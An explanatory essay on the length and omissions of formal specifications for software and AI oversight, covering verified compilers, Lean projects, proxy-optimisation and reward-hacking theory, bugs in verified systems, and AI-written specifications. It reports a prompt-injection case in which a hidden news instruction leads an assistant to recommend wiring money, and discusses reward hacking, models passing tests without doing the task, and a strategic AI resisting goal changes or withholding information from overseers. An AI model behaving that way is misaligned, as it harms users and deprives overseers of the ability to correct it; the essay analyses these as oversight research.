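CompCert's one-line theorem grows faster when the definitions it depends on are counted. It refers to the behavior of C programs, and Leroy needs 1,100 lines to define that behavior for the subset of C that the compiler accepts. He has to settle points that the C standard leaves open, such as what happens when a sum is too large to store. A reader also needs the definition of the target machine's language, but not those of the eight languages in between, because the proofs for the successive stages combine into one. These definitions rely on 10,000 lines of shared material on subjects such as machine arithmetic and memory. Some of it presumably serves only the proofs, but a strict count could exceed 11,000 lines.

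The compiler's parser has no specification. It turns the text of a program into the structured form that the definitions cover. Leroy asks what the text could mean other than what that structured form means. If nothing else gives the text a meaning, there is nothing to check the parser against.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, measured this kind of dependence across 500 theorems from 23 Lean software projects. On average, a theorem refers directly to about 14 other items, 2.3 from libraries and 11.6 from the project itself. Including those items' own references brings the total to about 49. Roughly half the theorems depend on a chain of at least five items, each depending on the next.

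These figures are only a rough guide to the length of a specification. Xin and colleagues include lemmas used in the proof, which a reader doesn't need to understand the statement. They leave out project items in the same file as the theorem, which the reader may need. They also seem not to count the definitions that library items depend on. For a set of university competition problems, they report 3.3 library items whether or not they follow references, but a problem about real numbers depends on Mathlib's definition of a real number, which depends on many other definitions.

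### One theorem with its definitions

The talk by Lean's developers contains a theorem small enough to take apart. It concerns a program in a toy programming language. The program reads a number into a variable *b* and copies it to *a*. It then doubles *a* and subtracts *b*, and repeats this pair of steps *n* times. If the input is 7, *a* goes from 7 to 14, back to 7, and so on, so it always ends up equal to the input. The theorem is

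∀ m l, Exec (generated_cmd n "a" "b") [] m l (spec m)

Here *m* and *l* are the computer's initial memory and variable values, and the empty brackets mean that the program has not read anything yet. The line means that running the program from any *m* and *l* leads to a state that satisfies `spec`. The line stays the same length when *n* is 1,000 and the program has over 2,000 commands.

To find out what has been proved, the reader has to look up `spec`, which requires the memory to be unchanged, the program to have read exactly one number, and *a* to equal that number. The reader also has to look up the program and `Exec`, which defines how any program in the language runs.

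| What the count includes | Total lines |
|---|---|
| The statement, with the line that names it | 2 |
| The condition on the final state | 4 |
| The program, and the notation for writing it | 12 |
| The language's commands, memory and record of inputs, and the rules for running a program | 33 |

These 33 lines rely on separate definitions of machine words, bytes, arithmetic expressions and how to look up a stored value. Those definitions in turn use Lean's own lists, strings and numbers.

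The lower rows matter because a mistake there can go unnoticed in the theorem. Suppose someone defined subtraction wrongly, so that *x* − *y* always gave *y*. Doubling *a* and subtracting *b* would then give *b*, which is the input, so the theorem would still be true. A reader who checked only the one-line statement would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

However, the definitions need checking only once. A theorem about a different program in the same language could reuse 25 of the 33 lines and would need about eight new ones. Ashby found the same gain in the thermostat.

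### Rules for AI agents

AI agents work in settings where nobody has built such a language. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) try writing specifications for three of them, each about twenty lines long. The notation is illustrative and no machine runs it, but the rules are specific enough to show what a short specification covers.

The first agent loads company data into a warehouse, a database for analysis that keeps old versions of each record. When a customer moves, the agent should keep the old address with its dates and mark the new one as current. One rule requires exactly one current row for every customer. Another requires each row's start date to come before its end date and forbids overlap between versions of the same customer's record, and a third forbids gaps in the history. The specification treats the agent as an adversary that may attempt any change, and the system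 rejects changes that break a rule.

A program could check all of these rules, but they cover only the format of the records, so an agent could give every customer the wrong address without breaking a rule. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a single change. Recording a move takes two steps, closing the old row and adding the new one. Between the steps, the customer has either no current row or two, depending on which step comes first. If the system checked each step separately, it would reject every correct update, so it has to treat the pair as one change. The standard way to do this is called a transaction, and database engineers would probably fill in the missing detail without noticing.

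The travel agent may search for flights and hotels, read the user's calendar, make bookings and charge the user's card. It may not charge more than the user's budget in one session. Charges above a threshold need the user's confirmation within 60 seconds. The agent must remove the user's name, email address and passport number from searches. These rules are supposed to hold even if a web page contains hidden instructions to the agent.

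Checking the budget rule is simple arithmetic once somebody has set the budget, but the agent could stay within it and still book a bad hotel because of instructions on a web page. The confirmation rule leaves the user a minute to judge the booking. It is also unclear when the agent has to ask the user, because the list of permissions requires explicit confirmation for every charge and the later rule mentions only large ones. Two programmers could reasonably build different systems. Somebody also has to decide whether the three redacted details are the right ones, since a home address or a medical appointment in the calendar may be just as private.

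The clinical agent answers doctors' questions about a patient's records and may suggest doses. It must cite an approved pharmacology source for every dose it suggests. Information about one patient must never appear in a session about another. Before suggesting a dose, the agent must check it against the patient's allergies and current medicines. Any known conflict blocks the suggestion and triggers an alert. The specification also gives a safety committee authority over the rules, requires sign-off from the medical director and the head of information security, and requires records to be kept for seven years.

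A program can check that a citation exists and comes from the approved collection, but the citation rule doesn't cover the medical question of whether the source supports this dose for this patient. The rule against conflicts depends on somebody's list of conflicts, and it blocks a drug with a minor conflict that a doctor might accept while watching the patient closely. The other rules depend on phrases such as "information about a patient" and "dosing recommendation". Most cases are clear, but a doctor might reasonably disagree with the programmer about whether "many clinicians start at 5 mg" is a recommendation.

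Kumar and Jha use these examples to argue that specification is the least developed of five layers of AI oversight. The others are making the agent's behaviour visible, controlling what it can affect, evaluating it, and passing problems to people. They hold that specification lacks a shared vocabulary, principles of good design, standards for combining different teams' work, and established ways to manage changes. Software engineering, database design and cryptography have all four. The rules for deployed AI agents, by contrast, are typically prompts that individual engineers change as they see fit, without review or a version history.

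The comparison does not establish the ranking, because it measures specification against three outside disciplines rather than the other four layers of oversight. Kumar and Jha themselves describe the last layer, passing problems to people, as weak in practice. Their verdict that specification has none of the four things is also too sweeping, since they praise Cedar, a language for access rules, for its formal definition, its way of combining policies and its version management. They rely on their own reading of existing systems and leave a structured survey for a later paper. Their diagnosis is more convincing for rules about what an agent may say or recommend than for access rules, where engineers have had years to agree on terms.

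They also describe a fictional financial firm whose assistant reads the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker hides an instruction in a news item, the assistant adds a recommendation to wire money, and a busy employee sends the email. In their view, the firm needed a two-line rule that the news may inform summaries but may not lead the assistant to recommend an action. The rule is this short only because it leaves a program to recognise what counts as a recommendation. For example, a summary reporting that a bank has told its customers to change their passwords could count as one.

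The data warehouse agent needs the least interpretation of the three. Kumar and Jha call its field unusually tractable because engineers have spent decades working out what a correct warehouse looks like and now only need to write it down for a machine. This is consistent with the figures for Lean and CompCert. A specification can be a few lines long when people have already built and agreed on the language it uses.

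### What nobody has measured

None of these figures gives the length of a specification of "safe" in an open setting, where an agent can do many kinds of things and people have not agreed in advance which of them matter. The available cases are also a biased sample, because engineers verify programs they know how to specify, such as kernels and sorting programs.

Even for seL4, Klein and colleagues warned that their proof did not make the kernel secure for any purpose, since "secure" would first need a formal definition and depends on the application. The team later proved two security properties, integrity and confidentiality. The seL4 project explains integrity as meaning that data cannot change without permission. Both definitions are short in English, but the designers of each system built on the kernel still have to specify who has permission to do what. For a personal assistant with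 access to someone's email, calendar and bank account, specifying those permissions might be most of the difficulty.

An experiment could measure how the length grows. Researchers would choose one kind of work, such as the firm's emails to clients, and have a panel of experienced people judge many of an agent's outputs. A separate team would write a specification in stages. At each stage, the researchers would record its length and how often it disagreed with the panel on outputs the writers had not seen. They should count the definitions written for the task separately from any borrowed from a library. They should also compress the text and report its size in bits, because a line of Isabelle and a line of English carry different amounts of information.

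How quickly disagreement falls as the specification grows matters more than the specification's length at any one stage. Suppose a 1,000-line specification disagrees with the panel on 8% of new outputs, and the firm wants 1%. If every additional 200 lines halve the disagreement, 1,600 lines are enough. If disagreement is instead inversely proportional to length, the firm needs 8,000 lines, and each further halving doubles the total. Disagreement is unlikely to fall below the rate at which a second panel disagrees with the first.

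Many of the new outputs should come from an AI system trying to get bad work accepted, because a sample of ordinary emails would contain few cases the writers had not thought of. The researchers should then repeat the test with a more capable system and count how many lines the writers have to add to get back to 1%. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the specification would have to keep growing as the systems improved. If the additions became smaller each time, or if a second firm could reuse most of the definitions, the work would be more like verifying software, where the early specifications take a lot of work and the later ones are short.

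## What happens when a specification leaves something out

A specification that gives the wrong verdict on 1% of outputs may work well, or it may be useless because the producer mostly delivers outputs from that 1%. How long the specification needs to be therefore depends on how much harm its omissions do. If they do little harm, the overseer can use a short predicate instead of one thousands of lines long.

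### Values that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but there is a limit to how much of all of them the world can hold at once. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score, called the proxy, for as long as it can.

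Suppose three attributes *a*, *b* and *c* share a budget of 12, and the true value is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last, and the true value falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero. The best split is (4, 4, 4), with a value of 4.16. Now suppose the overseer leaves out *c*, and the verifier accepts any split for which ln *a* + ln *b* is at least 3.5.

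| Split (*a*, *b*, *c*) | ln *a* + ln *b* | Verdict | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | Rejected | 4.16 |
| (5.9, 5.9, 0.2) | 3.55 | Accepted | 1.94 |
| (5.99, 5.99, 0.02) | 3.58 | Accepted | −0.33 |

The verifier rejects the best split and accepts two bad ones. Moving from the second row to the third raises the proxy by 0.03 but lowers the true value by 2.27. The proxy cannot exceed 2 ln 6, or about 3.58, but the true value falls without limit as *c* approaches zero.

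Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. If the robot ever settles, every attribute that its goal omits must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little further to increase one that the goal includes. For the loss to be unlimited, two further conditions must hold. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be compact for every *u*.) The other is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The robot then eventually pushes the true value below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes and however the robot optimises.

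The second condition matters a great deal in practice. If a law guaranteed at least 2 units of *c*, the robot would stop at (5, 5, 2), worth 3.91, and leaving *c* out of the goal would lower the true value by only 0.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If none of the four can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, which is a serious but limited loss.

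Whether an omission does harm also depends on whether the system can sacrifice what was left out to do better on what was specified. The two-line specification for sorting a list leaves out nearly everything people care about, but this is harmless because a sorting program can't sacrifice privacy or beauty to sort the list better. A personal assistant that can spend its user's money can make many such trades.

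### How rarely a proxy is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask which proxies a system could optimise without any risk of lowering the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, such that the proxy is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them.

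That holds only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on the proxy and has a true reward of 0.6. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time scores 0.5 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can adjust its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. The result also holds for just the policies that score close to the maximum.

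If the robot has only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist under a condition that the published theorem left out. The theorem covered any finite list containing two policies that behave differently. It fails if the list contains only those two and the true reward favours one, because a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either the same way as the true reward, which simplifies nothing, or the opposite way, which makes it hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility for errors in a system's model of the world, but has no comparable guarantee for finite lists in that case. This weakens the case for pairing a short safety specification with a roughly accurate world model.

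Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policy it underrates is one that no training process would find, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts the proxy as hacked only if optimising it yields less true reward than the reference policy does. This definition is closer to what most overseers want to know.

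### From scores to verdicts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't reward a producer for exceeding the pass mark, so results about maximising a score don't carry over directly. Suppose the overseer in the budget example lowers the mark from 3.5 to 2.7. The best split now passes, but so does (5.99, 5.99, 0.02), and the outcome depends on how the producer chooses between passing splits. A producer that picked one at random would leave *c* below 0.5 about 18% of the time. If *c* stood for care over users' privacy, and taking less care let the producer finish sooner, it would have a reason to leave *c* that low every time.

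The mark itself also matters, because a demanding one can be met only by neglecting *c*.

| Pass mark for ln *a* + ln *b* | Most *c* that a passing split can have | Best true value that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 4.29 | 4.16 |
| 3.0 | 3.04 | 4.11 |
| 3.5 | 0.49 | 2.79 |
| 3.58 | 0.02 | −0.28 |

In every row, the value of the worst split that passes has no lower limit, but the lower marks at least leave an honest producer room to do good work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a similar argument from economics, that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because the reward would draw effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving.

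Skalse and colleagues include a case in which the proxy is a simple step, much like a pass mark, and is still hackable. Suppose three outputs are worth 4, 5 and 10, and the verifier correctly accepts anything worth at least 5. A producer that always delivers the 5 passes every time. A producer that delivers the 4 half the time and the 10 half the time passes only half the time, though its work is worth 7 on average. Training on the pass rate would favour the first producer. For a safety test, that is usually the right choice, because the overseer cares more about excluding the 4 than about the average. A verifier can therefore be hackable in the formal sense and still do its job, as long as it accepts nothing bad. A conservative predicate meets that condition but rejects some good work.

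An omission is dangerous because it lets bad outputs pass, and the danger grows when the task is hard to do honestly. Suppose a producer keeps submitting attempts until one passes, as in Ashby's regulation by vetoer. If one attempt in 100,000 is a real solution and one in 1,000 exploits an omission, about 99% of accepted outputs will be exploits. The same omission would hardly matter if half of all attempts were real solutions.

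### Faults in verified systems

Software engineers have direct evidence of what omissions do, because they have looked for faults in programs already proved correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, for instance to keep copies of the same data, and the protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

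| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server wiped its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request only once |
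| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. This is impressive because they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for such bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. The faults they did find were mostly in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code.

Only two of the 16 faults were in the specification itself, but many of the others were omissions too. A proof about a server has to rest on assumptions about the network and the disk, and those assumptions are part of the definition of "correct". Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a function that came from verified code crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind,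 because it ran out of a kind of memory that the proofs did not cover.

In Chapar, the specification fault was in a small check on a program that uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. The check should have raised an alarm if someone could see the message but not the photo. Its author typed the wrong variable, so it tested for the message, which the program had just confirmed was there, and could never raise the alarm.

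The IronFleet fault is more worrying. A network can deliver the same request twice, so the server kept track of requests and ignored repeats, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. A bank using that server could pay a bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard ignoring repeats as part of the property they had proved. They added a comment to the code saying so. Whether the specification was wrong therefore depends on what its users thought it covered.

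Later studies have found faults in both specifications and code. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes the verification of another distributed system. Some safety violations existed only in the specification, and the code had some bugs that checking the specification could not have found. The engineers were surprised by how many bugs they first noticed while writing the specification and comparing it with the code, despite extensive earlier testing.

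*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library that nearly all Rust programs use, and credits Rust's existing tests and analysis tools for this. The project did find missing safety annotations, incorrect comments about safety, and documentation that misdescribed what functions do. So in well-tested code with a narrow property to prove, the gaps were mostly in what people had written about the code, and a programmer who relies on a wrong comment can still write a dangerous program.

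Cryptography engineers have argued in public about what a proof covers. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), from cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, says the firm disclosed eleven vulnerabilities in libraries made by the company Cryspen within about a month. Some were in the formal specifications underneath the verified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* mentions a bug in a fallback for certain processors and another in an unverified wrapper, but maintains that nobody has found a bug in the verified code. Both sides could be right, because code that faithfully follows a faulty specification contains no bug by the verifier's standard. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) calls the effect on users "false assurance". The complaint is fair if people choose a library because its makers call it verified and then run its unverified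 parts.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker checks a proof against the statement as written, not against what the statement's author had in mind. If someone specifies sorting by requiring only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof that it does so is valid. If a mathematician formalises Fermat's Last Theorem but forgets to require positive numbers, an AI system could correctly prove the statement false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A statement can also be empty because nothing meets its conditions. For example, any property holds for every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are no such numbers.

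Models commonly leave requirements out when they write both the specification and the proof. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a small model to translate Python programs into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Of 115 failures analysed, 60 had weak specifications. These programs often passed the verifier, but their specifications required less than a reference version did. In another 51 cases the verifier rejected the program, so the user at least knew something was wrong. The weak specifications are more dangerous, though the sample doesn't show how often they occur among all the model's outputs.

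A test suite is a much weaker predicate than most formal specifications. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that if a program fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. They also list audits of the test suites used to rank AI programmers. In one, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original suite failed an extended version.

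Amrollahi and colleagues then took six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark made from real repairs to Python projects. The faulty code had passed each project's own tests. They wrote a Lean specification for each bug, with a median length of 28 lines, and showed that the faulty code violates it and the repaired code satisfies it.

One bug was in SymPy, a library for algebra. A function was supposed to list the derangements of a sequence, meaning the rearrangements in which no item stays in its original place. The faulty code compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original. This made no difference for sequences that were already sorted, but for [1, 0], the code compared the candidate [1, 0] with [0, 1], found no matching positions, and accepted it even though no item had moved. The new specification requires every accepted candidate to differ from the original at every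 position.

A function that rejected every candidate would satisfy this specification too. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were targeting the property that the bug violates. They also wrote the specifications after the bugs were known, and selected these six from about twenty attempts. The case studies therefore show that a short specification can express what the tests missed, but not that someone writing one before the bug was known would have thought to include it.

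There is also some evidence that gaps in tests are often harmless. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote solutions to the 189 small Lean problems that Ye and colleagues collected, 113 solutions passed the tests but the model could not prove them right or wrong. It proved no test-passing program wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the 113 were probably correct. The risk is higher when a model has been trained on test results, because it can learn to pass the tests without doing the intended task.

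### Repairing omissions as they appear

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI reward functions to contracts, which people rely on all the time even though none are complete. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Some gaps are oversights, and others are deliberate because drafting costs money or a court could not check the facts. Sometimes the parties expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate or let a judge fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong reward functions are also "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

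Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that an incomplete contract works because of the institutions around it. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. They think listing such norms for the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong if the patients who needed it held the vase sacred. They want AI systems that can consult outside sources of norms, as the worker does. Language models can now do some of this, but their overseers then depend on how the models interpret those norms.

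Ashby describes a mechanical version of learning from mistakes, in which a regulator gets its information about a disturbance from the error it causes. The thermostat in a water-bath has no warning that someone is about to put in a cold flask, and responds only when the temperature begins to fall. Similarly, the body makes more red blood cells after a long shortage of oxygen. This kind of regulation requires no list of possible disturbances, which makes it attractive to an overseer who cannot foresee everything. It works in the water-bath because η, the set of acceptable temperatures, covers a range from 36 to 37°C. If the heater switches on at 36.3°C, the thermostat detects the error before the temperature leaves that range.

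Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repair can prevent the outcome their theorem predicts. In the earlier example with a budget of 12, suppose a robot that counts only *a* and *b* starts at (2, 2, 8). Each day it takes one unit from *c* and divides it between *a* and *b*.

| Day | Split | ln *a* + ln *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2, 8) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 2 | (3, 3, 6) | 2.20 | 3.99 |
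| 4 | (4, 4, 4) | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 6 | (5, 5, 2) | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 7 | (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 3.41 | 3.41 |

For the first four days, pursuing the incomplete goal improves things, because *a* and *b* are scarce and another unit of either is worth more than a unit of *c*. An overseer who checks on day 4 can stop the robot at the best possible split. An overseer who checks weekly finds things worse than at the start, and by day 8 *c* is gone.

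More generally, an overseer who names the attributes that currently matter most per unit of the budget will get real improvements as long as the changes are small enough. The overseer then has to look again and revise the goal before the robot moves too far. The robot must also not waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of *c* for a tiny gain in *a*, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. The overseer can reach the optimum by repeatedly naming the most and least valuable attributes and having the robot hold everything else fixed. Starting from (2, 2, 8), naming *a* and *c* leads to (5, 2, 5), naming *a* and *b* then leads to (3.5, 3.5, 5), and further rounds approach (4, 4, 4).

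Each goal here mentions only two attributes, so each specification is short. But at every round the overseer has to know the state of all three attributes and which is scarcest. The overseer still has to supply the selection that the first goal left out, but does so over several rounds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses repeated corrections, and proves that optimising the repaired proxy does no worse on the true reward than a reference policy.

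Repairing a specification can introduce a new error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for reaching a means to its goal. In its example, the agent maximises its proxy reward by staying at the means forever, because going on to the real goal brings one large reward followed by a long period with none. An overseer who rewards intermediate steps to help a slow agent could cause this behaviour.

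*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that when a proof fails, a company can either fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof goes through. Weakening the specification is tempting under pressure to release a product, and it can pass for engineering judgement. The article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

### When repair comes too late

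Ashby contrasts the water-bath with a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches. The mouse reacts to the threat rather than the disaster, because a mouse that waited for an error signal would be killed before it could learn from it. Some mistakes by AI systems also can't be corrected afterwards. For example, once confidential information has reached a trader, revising the rules will not make the trader forget it.

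To prevent irreversible errors, an overseer has to recognise threats, and so needs a description of them in advance. Repair was supposed to remove this burden of specification, but the burden remains for errors that can't be repaired. It may be smaller if there are few kinds of irreversible action and the overseer can require approval for all of them. For a database, deletion and publication might account for most of these. It is harder to list the irreversible things an agent can do in conversation.

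Repair also depends on someone noticing the error. In the table above, the proxy rises every day, and an overseer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress until *c* ran out. Ashby observes that a regulator that learns only from errors in the outcome gets less information the better it regulates, so its success can only be partial. Similarly, an overseer whose verifier almost never fails gets little evidence about what the verifier omits. After 1,000 outputs without a complaint, the overseer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% are bad. Even this assumes that someone would have noticed every bad output and that future outputs will resemble past ones.

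Omissions that have been harmless may not stay harmless, especially if a different person or system starts writing the code. IronFleet's missing requirement caused no errors because the developers had written the feature anyway. If somebody later asked an AI system to make the server faster and prove that it still meets the specification, the system could remove the bookkeeping that prevents repeated requests from being executed again and still produce a valid proof. The omission could then cause errors.

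Finally, the producer may not cooperate with the repair. A party to an incomplete contract can demand payment before agreeing to a change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic AI system might similarly resist changes to its reward function, or withhold information so that its overseer sees no reason to make them. They distinguish the right to decide from the knowledge needed to use it. An overseer who can change the goal but doesn't know what the system has been doing has only the right. They consider treating a system's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of good alignment, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from being corrected. But they note that such a system could get around this by asking often about matters on which it already agrees with its overseer and staying quiet about the rest.

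## Whether AI can write the specification, and who vouches for it

An overseer who finds a specification too long to write could ask an AI system to do it. Models already translate English requirements into Lean, so the overseer might only have to pick the best of several drafts or approve a single one. Ashby's idea of supplementation, in which a source other than the designer supplies part of the selection, helps show what this could achieve.

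### Choosing from a set of drafts

An overseer who picks one of three AI-written specifications supplies 1.6 bits, which is enough to reject the two worse drafts but not to add a requirement that all three leave out. In Ashby's example, the Queen also supplied 1.6 bits when she chose a penny stamp from three designs, and artists had already supplied nearly all of the other 50,000 bits. If every design had shown the wrong monarch, she could only have rejected them all, and her refusal alone would not have told the artists what to change.

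More drafts make it more likely that one is right, and choosing among them need not take long. Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need more centuries than he could write across a page. Someone who could ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would find it in just over four minutes at one question a second. Ten questions that each halved the remaining drafts would pick one out of 1,024.

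The overseer might not have to read the drafts. Ashby counts the owner who sets the switch on a radio as its designer, even if he doesn't know what is inside. For specifications, a program could look for an output that half the drafts accept and half reject, and the overseer would rule only on that output. If the program could keep finding such outputs, ten rulings would narrow about a thousand drafts to one. The remaining draft would be correct only if the original set included a correct one.

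### How often a model's draft is right

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a strict test of whether a model can write a correct specification. Each of its 161 problems describes a short function in English. The model writes a specification in Lean without seeing the human-written reference, then has to prove the two equivalent, meaning that exactly the same programs meet both. In a separate stage, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. In 2025 the best methods completed the specification stage for three problems, the program stage for 14, and both stages for one.

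Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove its draft specification equivalent to the reference had to explain whether the draft was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the English. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 references. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted all these findings.

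| Stage | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A reasonable reading of the English | 159 of 161 | 150 of 161 | 140 of 161 |
| Specification | Proved equivalent to a sound reference | 65 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Proof | Program proved to meet a sound reference | 70 of 78 | 72 of 78 | 53 of 78 |

The specification scores count a success in either of two runs, or any of three for Claude, while the proof scores come from one run. The proof row also leaves out two problems that other parts of the benchmark made impossible.

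The first row depends on the agents' own judgement, although the researchers inspected Claude's work for errors. By this measure, models nearly always understand English descriptions of small functions. The second row is more relevant to an overseer who has one particular reading in mind. For the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote a reasonable specification 78 times and the intended one 65 times. The other 13 reasonable specifications described something slightly different.

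Sosso and colleagues also took the 105 problems for which Claude had not matched the reference in its second run, and asked it for up to four drafts of each, covering every admissible reading. Claude wrote 290 drafts, and 15 of them, spread over 11 problems, matched. Faulty references caused most of the failures, but 24 of the problems had sound references, and Claude produced no matching draft for 15 of those. These were the harder problems, so an overseer would usually do better, but listing the possible readings did not reliably produce the intended one.

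Over half of the differences between reasonable readings concerned edge cases in the input, such as what a function should do with values it was never meant to receive. Programmers often don't care about these cases, so some mismatches would be harmless.

Other benchmarks use easier tests or measure something else. Ye and colleagues score specifications for soundness and completeness in their collection of Lean problems. A specification is sound if it accepts nothing that the reference rejects, and complete if it accepts everything that the reference accepts. An AI prover tries to prove both, but Sosso and colleagues say its attempts are rarely conclusive. The score then depends on test cases, where accepting a wrong output counts against soundness and rejecting a right output counts against completeness.

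*Vero* (2026) tests larger programs of several modules, but asks only for the code and the proof. The best agent fully solved 27 of its 43 projects, and ten projects were not solved by any agent in any form. That score measures how well agents meet specifications for larger programs, not whether they could have written the specifications. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) points out the same gap in earlier tests. Models had solved up to 97.8% of the tasks in some of them, but no test had required the whole job, from a plain-language description to a verified program.

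Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, is more pessimistic about drafts for whole programs. He asks whether an agent can produce a formal theorem that covers everything a program is supposed to do. Based on his work on VeriBench, which starts from Python programs, he answers "mostly no", though he gives no figure. His answer is compatible with Claude's 159 out of 161, because Thakur and colleagues' descriptions already contain the requirements for one small function, whereas an agent that starts from a program has to work out the requirements.

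Researchers' choice of test problems also shows how far they trust such drafts. When *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) selected 423 problems for measuring proof ability, it left out collections whose specifications models had translated from English documentation or informal Python. It kept two collections that models had translated into Lean from other formal languages. The difficulty seems to lie in translating an informal statement into a formal one.

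### Four ways to check a draft

A model can translate a draft specification back into English for the overseer to read. This catches a draft about the wrong thing altogether, but it works poorly where English is vague. If the overseer asks for the largest number in a list, one draft may require the answer 0 for an empty list and another may allow any answer. Both could naturally be translated as "returns the largest number in the list".

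The translator may also correct a mistake without mentioning it. The most common notational error in the CLEVER references, found in 15 problems, was writing "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of the intended "if the input is valid, then the output is right". No program can satisfy the first version on an invalid input. A model could easily translate both versions as the second, because that is what such specifications usually mean.

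The overseer can instead run the draft on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The wrong outputs matter because a specification that accepts everything passes every test made only of right ones. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay hosted by Imperial College London, advises programmers to test general properties on thousands of random inputs instead of relying on a few examples, but its sample property for sorting accepts wrong outputs. The property requires only that the output be in order, so a function that always returns an empty list passes. Either of the essay's two examples would have caught this error, though examples alone are not enough either.

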